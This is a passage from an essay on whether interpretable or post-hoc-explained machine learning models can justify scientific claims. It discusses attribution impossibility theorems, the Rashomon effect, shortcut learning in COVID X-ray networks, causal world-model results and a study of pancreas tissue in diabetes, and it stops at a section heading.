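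The gap has probably grown since. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network pretrained on many other tables. One version of it ranks first on the whole benchmark and on all four reported subsets. In *TabAbax* (2026), the best version of the additive model has an average rank of about 65 among 99 entries, though many of these entries are variants of the same few methods.

The loss can still be small in practice. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a readable neural network and compares it with XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, on seven classification tasks. XGBoost did better on six, but on five of those the difference was at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

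In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) attributes small accuracy gaps between simple and complicated models to noise. If two fields with the same recorded features can have very different yields, no model can predict either yield well, so a complicated model has little advantage over a simple one. Images have less of this noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin agrees that enormously complex networks dominate there. But Rudin says such networks can't noticeably improve predictions on noisy problems. That seems too strong now that a neural network leads the benchmark rankings for tabular data, although the benchmark may include datasets with little noise.

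"Readable" also covers a wide range of models. Rudin means a model that fits on an index card. The model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested includes a term for every pair of features, so with 20 features it would have 20 curves and 190 surfaces. A reader could look at each one but would struggle to keep them all in mind. It is also not obvious in advance which readable method to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 tabular datasets. Additive models and automatically discovered formulas were consistently best at predicting numbers, but there was no stable ranking for classification. The methods that aimed for the sparsest models also took much longer to train.

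For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training set. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from. They are only partly interpretable, because the network also learns what counts as similar. A biologist could see that the network matched two patches of tissue, but not whether it matched them by their nerves or by how dark they were.

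Losing accuracy matters especially in science, because the pattern that a readable model misses could be the discovery. Rudin answers that if a pattern is important enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, a readable model might find it too. Researchers can check this by training both, and Rudin accepts opaque models for this purpose, as a measure of how accurate a model can be. If the readable model does as well, there is little reason to explain the opaque one. If it does clearly worse, it has probably missed something in the data, which a post-hoc method may help to find.

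### What an attribution can reveal about a model

Researchers who keep the opaque model need a faithful e. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what anyone can infer from an attribution about how h behaves. Their main theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions for a case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.
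- *Linearity*: if h is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of h along a path from a baseline input to the actual input.

The user in the theorem wants to know how h's output would change if one feature changed a little. For example, the user might ask whether more rain would raise the predicted yield of a particular field, or whether a darker slide would change the diagnosis.

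Suppose h uses only rainfall, predicts 6 tonnes for a field with 600 millimetres of rain, and has an average prediction of 5 tonnes. By completeness, rainfall must get an attribution of 6 − 5 = +1. This number depends on h's prediction at 600 millimetres and its average prediction, but not on its slope. The predicted yield might still be rising at 600 millimetres, or it might have peaked at 550 and be falling because the ground is waterlogged. A flexible model can have either shape near 600 and adjust its predictions at other rainfall levels to keep the average at 5, so the attribution is +1 in both cases.

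Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the family of models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. For any behaviour near a given case and any attribution, some model has both. Now take any rule for interpreting attributions, such as "if the number is positive, more rain raises the prediction". Let its sensitivity be the chance that it correctly answers "rising" for the rising model on which it does worst, and its specificity the chance that it correctly answers "falling" for the falling model on which it does worst. Then

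sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

This is because some rising model and some falling model have the same attribution, so the rule has to treat them alike. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right about the first with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and guessed "rising" 70% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 = 1).

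A similar argument applies to whether h responds to a feature at all. In general, a Shapley value near zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Ruishan Liu and colleagues made this inference in a study of which patients cancer trials exclude. They took a value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death in two groups.

The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might still do well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the network's output, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain slope of h sometimes did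 much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

There is an easy way to avoid the theorem, because it limits only people who look at nothing but the attribution. To find out whether more rain raises the predicted yield, anyone with access to h can add some rain and run h again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will answer such a question if h can't change too abruptly. Suppose a random change to a feature has a 10% chance of revealing that h depends on it. The chance that n changes reveal it is then

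1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

which passes 90% at 22 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially when several features have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000.

Oh cites this work as evidence that methods designed for a particular task can be reliable. This slightly overstates the result, since the proof covers only this brute-force approach. Other methods, such as blurring parts of an image to see which matter, have often done better than SHAP in tests, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that nobody has proved when they work. The safer lesson is to decide exactly what one wants to know about h and then run h to find out.

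### Why short and faithful explanations are hard to find

Even with a precise question, the ideal explanation may be impractical to find. Oh cites proofs by Shahaf Bassan and colleagues and by Federico Adolfi and colleagues about how long it takes to find an explanation that is both short and faithful. Adolfi's group studied the search for a small circuit within a network that can do the work of the whole network. Most versions of these problems are NP-hard or worse. Nobody knows a method that always solves such problems in a reasonable time as the model grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

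Trying every set of inputs to find the smallest one that guarantees a prediction can take a long time. With 30 inputs there are about a billion sets, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰.

These results don't clearly favour readable models, because finding the best readable model is also hard in the worst case. Yet the search for the three-rule list took less than a minute, and researchers might likewise find short, faithful explanations for many of the models they care about.

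But a failed search for a readable model is easier to notice than a bad explanation of an opaque one. If the search goes badly, the model makes more mistakes on held-out data, and anyone can count them. A bad explanation doesn't change the opaque model's accuracy, and it may look as convincing as a good one.

### What a reader can check

Oh correctly replies to Rudin that a readable model is itself only an approximation of the world. But people can check what a readable model uses by reading it. Anyone can see that a list of three rules doesn't mention the darkness of a slide, whereas checking whether an opaque model h uses it requires the kind of tests that Bilodeau and colleagues describe. Rudin gives the example of a network that Zech and colleagues trained on chest X-rays, which was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared in the images and indicated the type of equipment. Rudin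 says that either an interpretable model or an explained one would have exposed this, so a post-hoc method may be good enough for gross errors like this one.

We also learn less about f from reading h than we might hope. Gambhir and colleagues point out that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant. The electrode model h = X₁ − X₂ is easy to read, but its weights gave the false impression that both electrodes picked up the brain signal.

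Not every scientific use of a model requires understanding how it works. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a network that replaces a slow simulation. Physicists already understand the simulation, so they can accept an opaque substitute once they have checked where it reproduces the original. Gambhir and colleagues think discovery is different, because scientists must understand how a model works before they can connect it to what they already know.

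### Many good models, many stories

Rudin's main reason for expecting readable models to exist creates a problem for both sides of the debate. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four accounts of a murder conflict. Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some are probably simple.

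The argument's one assumption is that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ. A ball of radius δ around a complicated model therefore contains a simple one. If the set of good models has room for five such balls that don't overlap, it must contain at least five simple models. Noise tends to make the set larger. When unrecorded hail and pests affect the yields, many slightly different rainfall curves fit the data about equally well.

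Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate both sides of this with data on people's credit histories, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. The organisers had asked for opaque models with explanations attached, because they thought no readable model would be accurate enough. A readable additive model turned out to be as accurate as any. But permutation importance, the rise in error when one feature is shuffled, showed that the models depended on very different things:

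| Model | Accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The accuracies are uncertain by about two percentage points, so they don't show which model is best. Someone who trained only the logistic regression would conclude that the share of the credit limit in use matters most, while someone who trained only the additive model would conclude that it doesn't matter. Both could describe their own model perfectly, and both models are fairly easy to read, so neither faithfulness nor readability resolves the disagreement.

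This adds to a known problem with explanations of opaque models. Oh cites a study by Wei and colleagues in which many popular methods failed to give stable explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose rainfall and soil moisture rise and fall together, and one good wheat model relies more on rainfall while another relies more on moisture. If a ranking must always put one feature ahead of the other, it can be faithful to both models only by changing the order between them, which makes it unstable.

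The paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two correlated features in boosted trees, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the ratio is about 5, although experiments suggested a correction to the formula. One remedy is to train many models and combine their attributions, so that rainfall and moisture receive roughly equal values. The combined attributions are less misleading about the data, but they no longer describe any one of the models.

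Rudin and colleagues recommend something similar for readable models. Researchers can now list all the good decision trees instead of training just one. For one dataset of criminal records, Rudin and colleagues' software displayed the 1,365 best small trees. If every good model relied on a feature, that would be much stronger evidence that the feature carries information about the outcome than a high score in one model. Specialists can also look through the list for a tree that fits what they know, although this makes it easy to choose one that confirms what they already believe.

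How far good models can disagree depends on the question. Under squared error, the amount by which a model's expected error exceeds the minimum is

E[(h(X) − h*(X))²]

where h* is the best possible predictor. If two models each exceed the minimum by at most ε, the typical difference between their predictions is at most 2√ε. For two wheat models within 0.01 of the minimum, measured in squared tonnes per hectare, that is 0.2 tonnes. So if both models really are close to the best possible one, a curve like Laura's, which averages predictions over realistic cases, should come out much the same for either.

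Nothing similar holds for unrealistic cases. Shuffling one feature creates many of these, which may explain some of the disagreement in the table. Two models can also be equally accurate without either being close to h*, and then their predictions may differ a good deal even on realistic cases.

Better statistics can't settle every disagreement. If rainfall and soil moisture always go together in the data, no analysis of the data will show which one the wheat responds to. Rudin accepts a version of this point. Breiman hoped that simple models would help reveal causes, but Rudin thinks people can investigate causes without relying on any single model, simple or not. Rudin favors replacing opaque models because readable ones make it easier to find mistakes and work with specialists, but does not present them as a way to identify causes.

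### Building the structure in during training

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) aims for more than readability. It argues that post-hoc analysis interprets the model, not the world, and that the model may not contain the world's structure. It cites a network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits. The network predicted the orbits accurately, but tests of what it had learned found no Newtonian mechanics, so even a perfect explanation of it couldn't reveal the law of gravity.

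Posner and colleagues conclude that the structure has to come from training. They propose "Mechanistic World Models", whose basic unit is a mechanism. In the notation used here (with g in place of their f) it is a pair

m = (V, g)

where V is a set of things with their properties, and g is the way they change. For gravity, V would contain the masses and positions of two bodies, and g would be the rule for how they attract each other. The system would learn this mechanism once and reuse it for planets, moons and comets. Training would favour the smallest collection of mechanisms that accounts for the most observations. When something new came up, the system would first try to combine or adjust the mechanisms it already had.

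This differs from Rudin's approach, which restricts a model's form so that people can read it. A short list of rules can be easy to read even if none of them corresponds to a process in nature. Posner and colleagues want each part of the model to stand for something, as the symbols in Newton's law do. Freiesleben and colleagues had given up on this for neural networks and looked for meaning only in the model as a whole.

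The proposal is a blueprint, so it has no track record yet to compare with that of additive models or SHAP. It is also subject to the Rashomon effect, because different collections of mechanisms could account for the same observations equally well. Favouring the smallest collection is one way to choose between them, but that collection may not be the true one.

An example that Posner and colleagues take from the philosophy of science shows another difficulty. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow:

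height = shadow × tan(angle)

The equation is short, accurate and easy to read, and it works for every flagpole. But it doesn't show that the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. Observations of poles and shadows can't show this either, because they fit the equation equally well in both directions. To find out which explains the other, someone has to change one of them, for example by shortening the pole, and see what happens to the other. Posner and colleagues include designing experiments among the abilities they want such systems to have.

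## Whether a correct account of the model is an account of the world

Oh and Jin argue that opaque models have the same problem as the flagpole equation. They think a model h and its explanation e can't together justify a claim about the structure of the phenomenon f, no matter how reliable the model or how faithful the explanation.

They use "structure" to mean causes and mechanisms, including what would happen if someone changed part of f. Regularities that are only useful for prediction don't count. The argument therefore doesn't apply to Laura's curve, which only describes an association, but it does apply to the suggestion that signals from fat cells affect the islets of the pancreas.

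### What the two standards measure

A reliable model h gives researchers a reason to believe its further predictions, even if nobody knows how it makes them. Oh and Jin accept this part of Durán's computational reliabilism. A faithful explanation e correctly describes a piece of software.

Researchers check reliability against outcomes and faithfulness against h, so even perfect results on both wouldn't show that h shares the structure of f. A more faithful e describes h better, and a more reliable h matches the outcomes of f better, but h may still produce those outcomes in a different way. In the electrode example, an input that mattered a great deal to h carried none of the brain signal. To tell whether a model has found the structure of f or only matched its outcomes, researchers need other evidence, such as established theory, similar systems whose structure is already known, or experiments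 on f.

Some tests of faithfulness do seem to involve the world, such as checking whether a saliency map highlights the same parts of a slide that a pathologist has marked. Oh and Jin point out that such a test supports e only if h already tracks f. A network that relied on the darkness of the slides would violate this assumption.

They support the argument with three cases, in which h matches f over a wider and wider range.

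### X-ray models that relied on lettering

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what such networks relied on.

In the usual training data, X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another, so any difference between the sources was also a difference between the two groups. DeGrave and colleagues' version combined 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital with 408 positive ones from websites and the figures of scientific papers. A network can do well on such data by learning to recognise the datasets instead of the disease, as Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three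 worked.

DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset that should have been better, because all of its images came from the region around Valencia in Spain. They trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. The score was the chance that a network would rate a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. One set of networks scored 0.992 on its own dataset and 0.76 on the other, while the second set fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The networks therefore lost about 47% and 60% of their margin over guessing.

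Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset. Counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it did not help either. This result made it less likely that the networks had learned genuine signs that some patients lacked.

Saliency maps suggested what had gone wrong. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the outline of the heart and the laterality markers, which are letters that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

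To check the maps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about even. For the positive image, they fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much as swapping the markers had, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more.

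So the explanation was faithful, at least about the markers, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a guide to the disease. Oh and Jin stress that the maps presented the markers in exactly the same way as the lungs. To see that the markers were irrelevant, people had to know what radiologists look for and where the images had come from.

The case also supports Oh's earlier point that an explanation can be valuable when it looks bad. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanations of this kind. Janizek adds that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after someone looks at many.

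### A shortcut that survives every test

The markers were relatively easy to catch because the networks did worse on the other dataset. In both datasets, however, patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the positive images. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, so posture may account for some of the performance that the networks kept on the other dataset. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from genuine signs of disease.

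Oh and Jin ask what would happen if posture went with the disease in every population that anyone could test. A model that relies on lung damage and one that relies on posture could then make the same predictions for every available patient, and so get the same test results. Testing at another hospital would distinguish them only if posture didn't go with the disease there. The posture model would then fail and researchers would notice, as they did with the markers.

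One patient who was ill but had a healthy person's posture would settle the matter, but by assumption no such patient ever appears. Researchers would have to add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward where the staff position everyone the same way. Both would require knowing something about f beforehand.

A faithful explanation e seems to contribute more here than Oh and Jin acknowledge. We can't tell the two models apart from their test results, but we can from their explanations, because one cites the lungs and the other the shoulders. Any radiologist knows that high shoulders aren't a symptom of COVID-19. This outside knowledge is still essential, but it is very easy to obtain and would be useless without e.

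It is harder to learn about the world from a correct account of the model when nobody knows which feature actually affects the outcome. If every field near a hedge also has richer soil, a faithful report that h relies on hedges isn't enough for an agronomist to know whether hedges help wheat.

It can also be unclear what counts as a shortcut. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that detects from an X-ray that the patient is old, and infers that COVID-19 is more likely because the disease is more common in older people. The inference isn't wrong, but a doctor would expect the system to base its result on the lungs.

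### Two perfect predictors

In the last case there is no shortcut, and h agrees with f on every input. Oh and Jin argue that even this agreement would not be enough, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

In a simple version of the wheat example, each millimetre of rain adds 2 units of moisture to the soil, and each unit of moisture adds 3 kilograms of wheat. One model doubles the rainfall and then triples the result. Another triples the rainfall and then doubles the result. Both multiply rainfall by 6, so both are always right. A faithful step-by-step account of the first model includes a number equal to the soil moisture, while a faithful account of the second includes a number, three times the rainfall, that corresponds to nothing in the field.

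Suppose a scientist has the first model and concludes that the intermediate number is a real quantity in the soil. The conclusion is true, but Oh and Jin say the scientist doesn't know it. Someone with the second model would have an equally reliable h and an equally faithful e, and would reach a false conclusion by the same reasoning. The first scientist was right only because training happened to produce the right model. Oh and Jin argue that credentials that are equally good when a belief is false can't justify it when it is true.

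As a general rule, this is too strict. A good medical test gives a few healthy people a positive result, and those people have the same evidence as people who are ill. A positive result is still a good reason to think someone is ill if it is much more common among the ill. Whether evidence is a good reason for a belief depends on how often that kind of evidence goes with a false belief.

The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose training was equally likely to produce any of 100 models. Only one shares the structure of f, and ten, including that one, predict perfectly. Learning that h predicts perfectly then raises the chance that it shares f's structure from 1% to 10%. So reliability can be evidence about structure even though nobody used the structure to calculate the reliability. If nine of the ten perfect predictors shared the structure, the chance would be 90%, and a scientist who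 relied on e would need little luck to be right.

Oh and Jin could reply that someone has to find out whether the proportion is one in ten or nine in ten, and that neither reliability nor faithfulness shows which. This seems right. To estimate the proportion, researchers could train networks on phenomena whose structure is already known and see how often the networks learn that structure.

One such test is a study of planetary orbits by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which examined how a network that predicted orbits accurately would extrapolate from a small amount of information. A search for a formula that fitted its predictions of forces produced a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likens this kind of success to that of Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, rather than that of Newton, who gave the laws of motion behind them.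 It notes that the problem persisted even with 20 billion training tokens (small units of data). One phenomenon isn't enough to estimate how often such failures occur, but gravity should have been a favourable case because its law is so simple.

### Building the causes in

One response is to allow only models organised in the same way as f. Agronomists could design a network that first calculates soil moisture from rainfall and then yield from moisture. A faithful explanation of this network would describe something real about the field.

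Oh and Jin agree, but say that the agronomists put the structure there themselves. The design is a claim about f, and it needs outside support as much as a claim made after training does. They think structure can also enter through the data, for instance if researchers choose X-rays so that the source no longer correlates with the diagnosis. It can enter through interpretation too, when scientists treat a feature as part of a mechanism only if independent theory already allows it.

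They also argue that the design constrains only the steps it specifies. It makes the network calculate soil moisture as an intermediate step, but not in a way that matches how rain actually soaks into soil. Two networks could therefore still make the same predictions while calculating moisture differently. The agronomists could specify every detail, but then the network would have nothing left to learn.

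This reply is right about where the assumption comes from, but it leaves out what people can learn with its help. Suppose the agronomists assume that rain affects wheat only through moisture, and the trained network shows that extra moisture stops helping above a certain level. That level came from the data by way of h, not from the design, and it is a discovery about f if the assumption is true. Ordinary estimates of causal effects also depend on outside assumptions, and they too can tell people more than those assumptions contain.

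### Whether the argument proves too much

Data can fit more than one theory even when people write the theories. In Tycho Brahe's system, the sun moves around the Earth and the other planets move around the sun. In Copernicus's system, the Earth and the other planets all move around the sun. With suitable orbits, the two systems give the same positions for the planets in our sky. If Oh and Jin's argument shows that nobody can learn structure from a network, it might also seem to show that nobody could have learned that the Earth moves.

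But astronomers didn't learn this from the positions of the planets alone. They also had Newton's physics, and later they measured the small yearly shifts in the stars' apparent positions that one would expect if the Earth moves. Oh and Jin can therefore apply their argument to theories of every kind. Accurate predictions of one sort of outcome are not enough to establish a mechanism, whether a person or a machine made them.

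The argument survives the objection, but it no longer applies only to opaque models. Networks still differ in degree from theories like Copernicus's. It was clear what the parts of his theory stood for, so astronomers could work out what else ought to be true if it were correct. Scientists can't do this with a network until they have some account of what it has learned. A network can also fit far more patterns than a theory with a few adjustable numbers, so there are more ways for it to predict the outcomes correctly while being wrong about the mechanism.

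### Predicting the effects of interventions

The two wheat models predict perfectly only while all the moisture comes from rain. If a farmer irrigates a dry field, a model that takes rainfall as its only input will predict a poor crop. To predict correctly, it would have to account for the moisture. This suggests that Oh and Jin's argument might weaken if h also had to be right about what happens when people intervene.

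Suppose that 100 of 1,000 wheat fields have a fungus. Spots appear on the leaves in 90 of the infected fields and 90 of the uninfected fields, so half of the 180 fields with spots are infected. The spots might be symptoms of the fungus, or they might be wounds that let it in. A model trained on these fields can predict infection equally well in either case. Now suppose researchers produce the spots artificially in every field. If spots are symptoms, 10% of the fields will be infected, as before. If they are wounds that let the fungus in, 50% will be. If a model predicts the correct figure when the only new information it receives is that someone produced the spots, its prediction reveals whether the spots cause infection or result from it.

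Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general result of this kind. It has demanding assumptions:

- The task is a single decision, such as a prediction, and the decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects how well it turns out. This includes classification but excludes most problems of control.
- The best way of deciding depends on the environment. If one policy were always best, following it would reveal nothing.
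- The environment consists of variables with a finite number of possible values, and these include all the common causes. The model need not observe all of them. Whoever analyses its decisions knows how they are scored.
- The model does well after every "local" intervention on any of the variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that takes no account of the others, for example by fixing its value or adding 3 to it.
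- The model receives the information about which intervention has taken place.

In "almost all" environments, if the model always makes the best possible decision, its decisions are enough to infer the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect the score. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely outcomes vary but never their average. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, they are enough to infer an approximate causal model. The errors in this causal model grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causes.

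It may seem surprising that decisions contain so much information. The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. Suppose a model has to say whether a field is infected, knows nothing about that particular field, and scores a point for being right. Let r be the share of fields with the fungus. Researchers infect a random proportion p of all the fields, so the share becomes r + (1 − r)p. The best answer switches from "no" to "yes" when this passes one half:

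r + (1 − r)p = 1/2

If the switch comes at p = 4/9, then r must be 0.1. The model never stated this probability, but its decisions revealed it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that pursue goals over many steps. Here the agent's actions do affect the environment. The agent can observe the environment fully, and its policy contains no randomness. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities never change. The agent has at least two possible actions. For every goal made up of at most n stages, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

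√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that is perfect at goals of up to 51 stages, the method estimates a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it worked well on average even with agents that failed completely at some goals.

This second result supports claims about causes less than its title may suggest. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its action need not have learned these probabilities. Success at new goals in a fixed environment does not show which way causation runs between two variables at the same moment, such as the fungus and the spots. The earlier theorem can determine the direction because it requires success after the environment has changed.

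Both results count against Oh and Jin's claim that agreement in behaviour determines nothing about structure, since enough of the right behaviour can determine much of the structure. But to find out whether a model behaves correctly under all those interventions, researchers have to intervene on f or already know what would happen if they did, and Oh and Jin class this as outside evidence. Researchers who had carried out all the experiments could also work out the causal relations without h.

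The theorem also recovers only limited structure. This structure may show that rain affects wheat through moisture, but not how rain affects moisture or how moisture affects wheat, so Oh and Jin's point about finer levels still applies. Richens and Everitt may be right that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller, but the X-ray networks don't seem robust enough, since they lost about half their performance just from a change of hospital.

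The theorems are perhaps more useful as a guide to what to test. Each correct prediction of an intervention rules out some of the structures that h might have learned, so partial success is useful even if no model ever passes every test. Some current models do poorly on such tests. Posner and colleagues cite a study which found that networks trained on gene activity in single cells were no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

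### Looking inside the network

All of this evidence comes from behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability instead examines a network's internal units and tries to trace the computation, or "circuit", that produces an output. This gives a much more detailed e than a list of important features, and it may seem a better way to find the structure of f.

Oh and Jin say in a footnote that a circuit-level account still comes from h alone, so it is more informative about the network but no more informative about the world. For example, an account of the circuit in the wheat model that triples and then doubles could get every step right and still mention a quantity that doesn't exist in the field.

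Results so far are mixed. Posner and colleagues report that researchers have found features inside protein models that correspond to binding sites, where other molecules attach, and to common structural patterns. But the circuits found in two models of single cells, Geneformer and scGPT, reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. Biologists could judge both results because they already knew something about the proteins or the genes.

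A network trained on the board game Othello gives some of the best evidence that a model can represent what it is predicting. Richens and Everitt describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered the representation, the predictions changed as if a piece on the board had changed. But the researchers could recognize the representation because they already knew what an Othello board looks like. With a network trained on an unfamiliar disease, they could show that the network uses some internal quantity, but they would have no known structure of the disease to compare it with.

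Richens and colleagues raise two further problems. Researchers often find a representation by training a second model, called a probe, to read a known quantity from the network's units. It may then be unclear whether the information about the world is in the network, the probe or the combination of the two. They also see a risk of circular reasoning in experiments like the one with Othello. Researchers who assume that a network with a genuine world model will respond sensibly to changes in that model are close to assuming from the start that the model is causal.

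These are reasons for caution about what such studies establish, but the studies still have some value. If a method repeatedly finds features that biologists recognise, that is some reason to take the next feature it finds seriously, even if nobody recognises it. The reason comes from the method's record on known cases, which, again, a description of h does not contain.

### What the argument leaves standing

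Oh and Jin distinguish two things scientists might want from reliability and faithfulness. On the "strong reading", the two together support a claim about how f actually works. On the "weak reading", they support only a claim about how f might work, or a grasp of which things in a domain go together. The argument is meant to rule out only the strong reading.

They add that scientists already behave as if the strong reading were wrong. A scientist with an accurate network and a faithful attribution would consult the literature and do further experiments before publishing a claim about a mechanism. If this is generally true, the argument corrects a mistake that careful researchers seldom make. It may still help their readers, who have to tell from a published paper how much of the support for a mechanism came from e.

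The weak reading also needs support from outside the model. Oh and Jin say that a description of h becomes a serious hypothesis about f only if it is related to existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems that people already understand, or can be tested on f. The last condition is too easy to meet. Researchers could test whether a style of lettering gives people COVID-19, but nobody would call that a serious hypothesis. In practice, researchers have to rely mostly on existing knowledge to decide which descriptions are serious hypotheses.

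### Whether Oh's two papers agree

Oh's earlier defence of post-hoc explanations is consistent with the later paper with Jin, because the cycle described in the defence includes domain knowledge and empirical tests. Oh never argued that h and e are enough by themselves. A scientist could accept everything in the paper with Jin and still follow the cycle unchanged.

The emphasis is very different, though. Oh had described e as a "primary epistemic window" into complex phenomena and credited the whole cycle with the justification. Oh and Jin warn against reading an explanation as a window onto the phenomenon, because this treats a description of the model as a justification for a belief about the world. In their account, h and e supply a candidate mechanism, but the support for calling it real comes from corroboration, meaning evidence from outside both.

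This favours the modest reading of Oh's original argument, on which the explanation may contribute only the idea to be tested. Oh and Jin don't go quite that far, since they accept that a reliable h gives some evidence about outcomes. But they give no reason to think that a hypothesis from e is more likely to be true than one from another source, which the more ambitious reading requires.

They also don't settle what counts as good corroboration, which they call the right question to ask next. The sources they mention vary widely in strength. A literature search may show only that a mechanism is plausible, whereas an experiment on f can show that the mechanism is wrong.

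Their posture example suggests that a finding is good corroboration only if it would probably have come out differently were the hypothesis false. If posture goes with the disease everywhere, finding the same association at ten more hospitals adds nothing, because it would turn up whether or not posture had anything to do with the disease. An agronomist can get good corroboration by putting up windbreaks beside randomly chosen fields, but may not get it by finding higher yields near hedges on another thousand farms if those hedges also stand on old pasture.

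## A test case: tissue changes in type 2 diabetes

Oh's account relies on one real example, the study of pancreas tissue, so it matters whether the study's findings would probably have come out differently if its hypotheses were false. Oh used a 2024 version of the study. The final version, *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections* (Klein, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026), has the same main results but somewhat more cautious wording.

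In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin, and the β-cells release too little of it. Pathologists have reported several changes in the pancreas, such as scarring and a loss of β-cells, but people vary so much that nobody can reliably tell from a slide whether the donor had diabetes. Klein and colleagues hoped that a network could do so, and that explanation methods would reveal which features of the tissue it had used.

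### From tissue to prediction

The tissue came from 100 living people, 35 of them with type 2 diabetes, who had surgery for various pancreatic disorders in Tübingen or Dresden. The team used six stains, which mark the islets' main hormone-producing cells (α-, β- and δ-cells), blood vessels, fat cells and nerve fibres. Each donor had six slides with one stain each, plus two fluorescent slides, one stained for α-cells, δ-cells and nerves and the other for β-cells, vessels and fat.

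A whole slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cut it into square patches about 115 micrometres wide. A network that had already learned from ordinary photographs turned each patch k into a list of numbers, vₖ. A second network gave each patch an attention score, aₖ, and based its prediction on the weighted sum

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A patch with a high score therefore has a large influence on the prediction.

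The team developed the models on 75 donors and held back the other 25 for testing. For each type of slide, they trained 15 versions on different selections of 60 donors and averaged the predictions. They scored the result by AUROC, as DeGrave and colleagues did for the X-ray networks. Here, AUROC measures how often the model rates a random donor with diabetes above a random donor without it. The best model, which used the first fluorescent slide, scored 0.956. If the held-out donors had diabetes in the same proportion as the rest, about 9 had it and 16 did not, which makes about 144 pairs. The model put about six of those pairs in the wrong order.

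This score is impressive for a task that pathologists can't do, but it comes from only 25 donors. A standard formula gives it a standard error of about 0.05. The score was also the highest of several on the same 25 people, so it is probably a little too high.

The held-out donors came from the same two hospitals as the others, so there was no test like the one that exposed the X-ray networks. Klein and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by balancing the Tübingen cases during training, because diabetes was less evenly represented among those donors than among the Dresden donors. But donors with diabetes also differed from those without it in age, weight and rates of chronic pancreatitis, a lasting inflammation of the pancreas. The network might have predicted diabetes partly by recognising an older or an inflamed pancreas.

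### From heat maps to measurements

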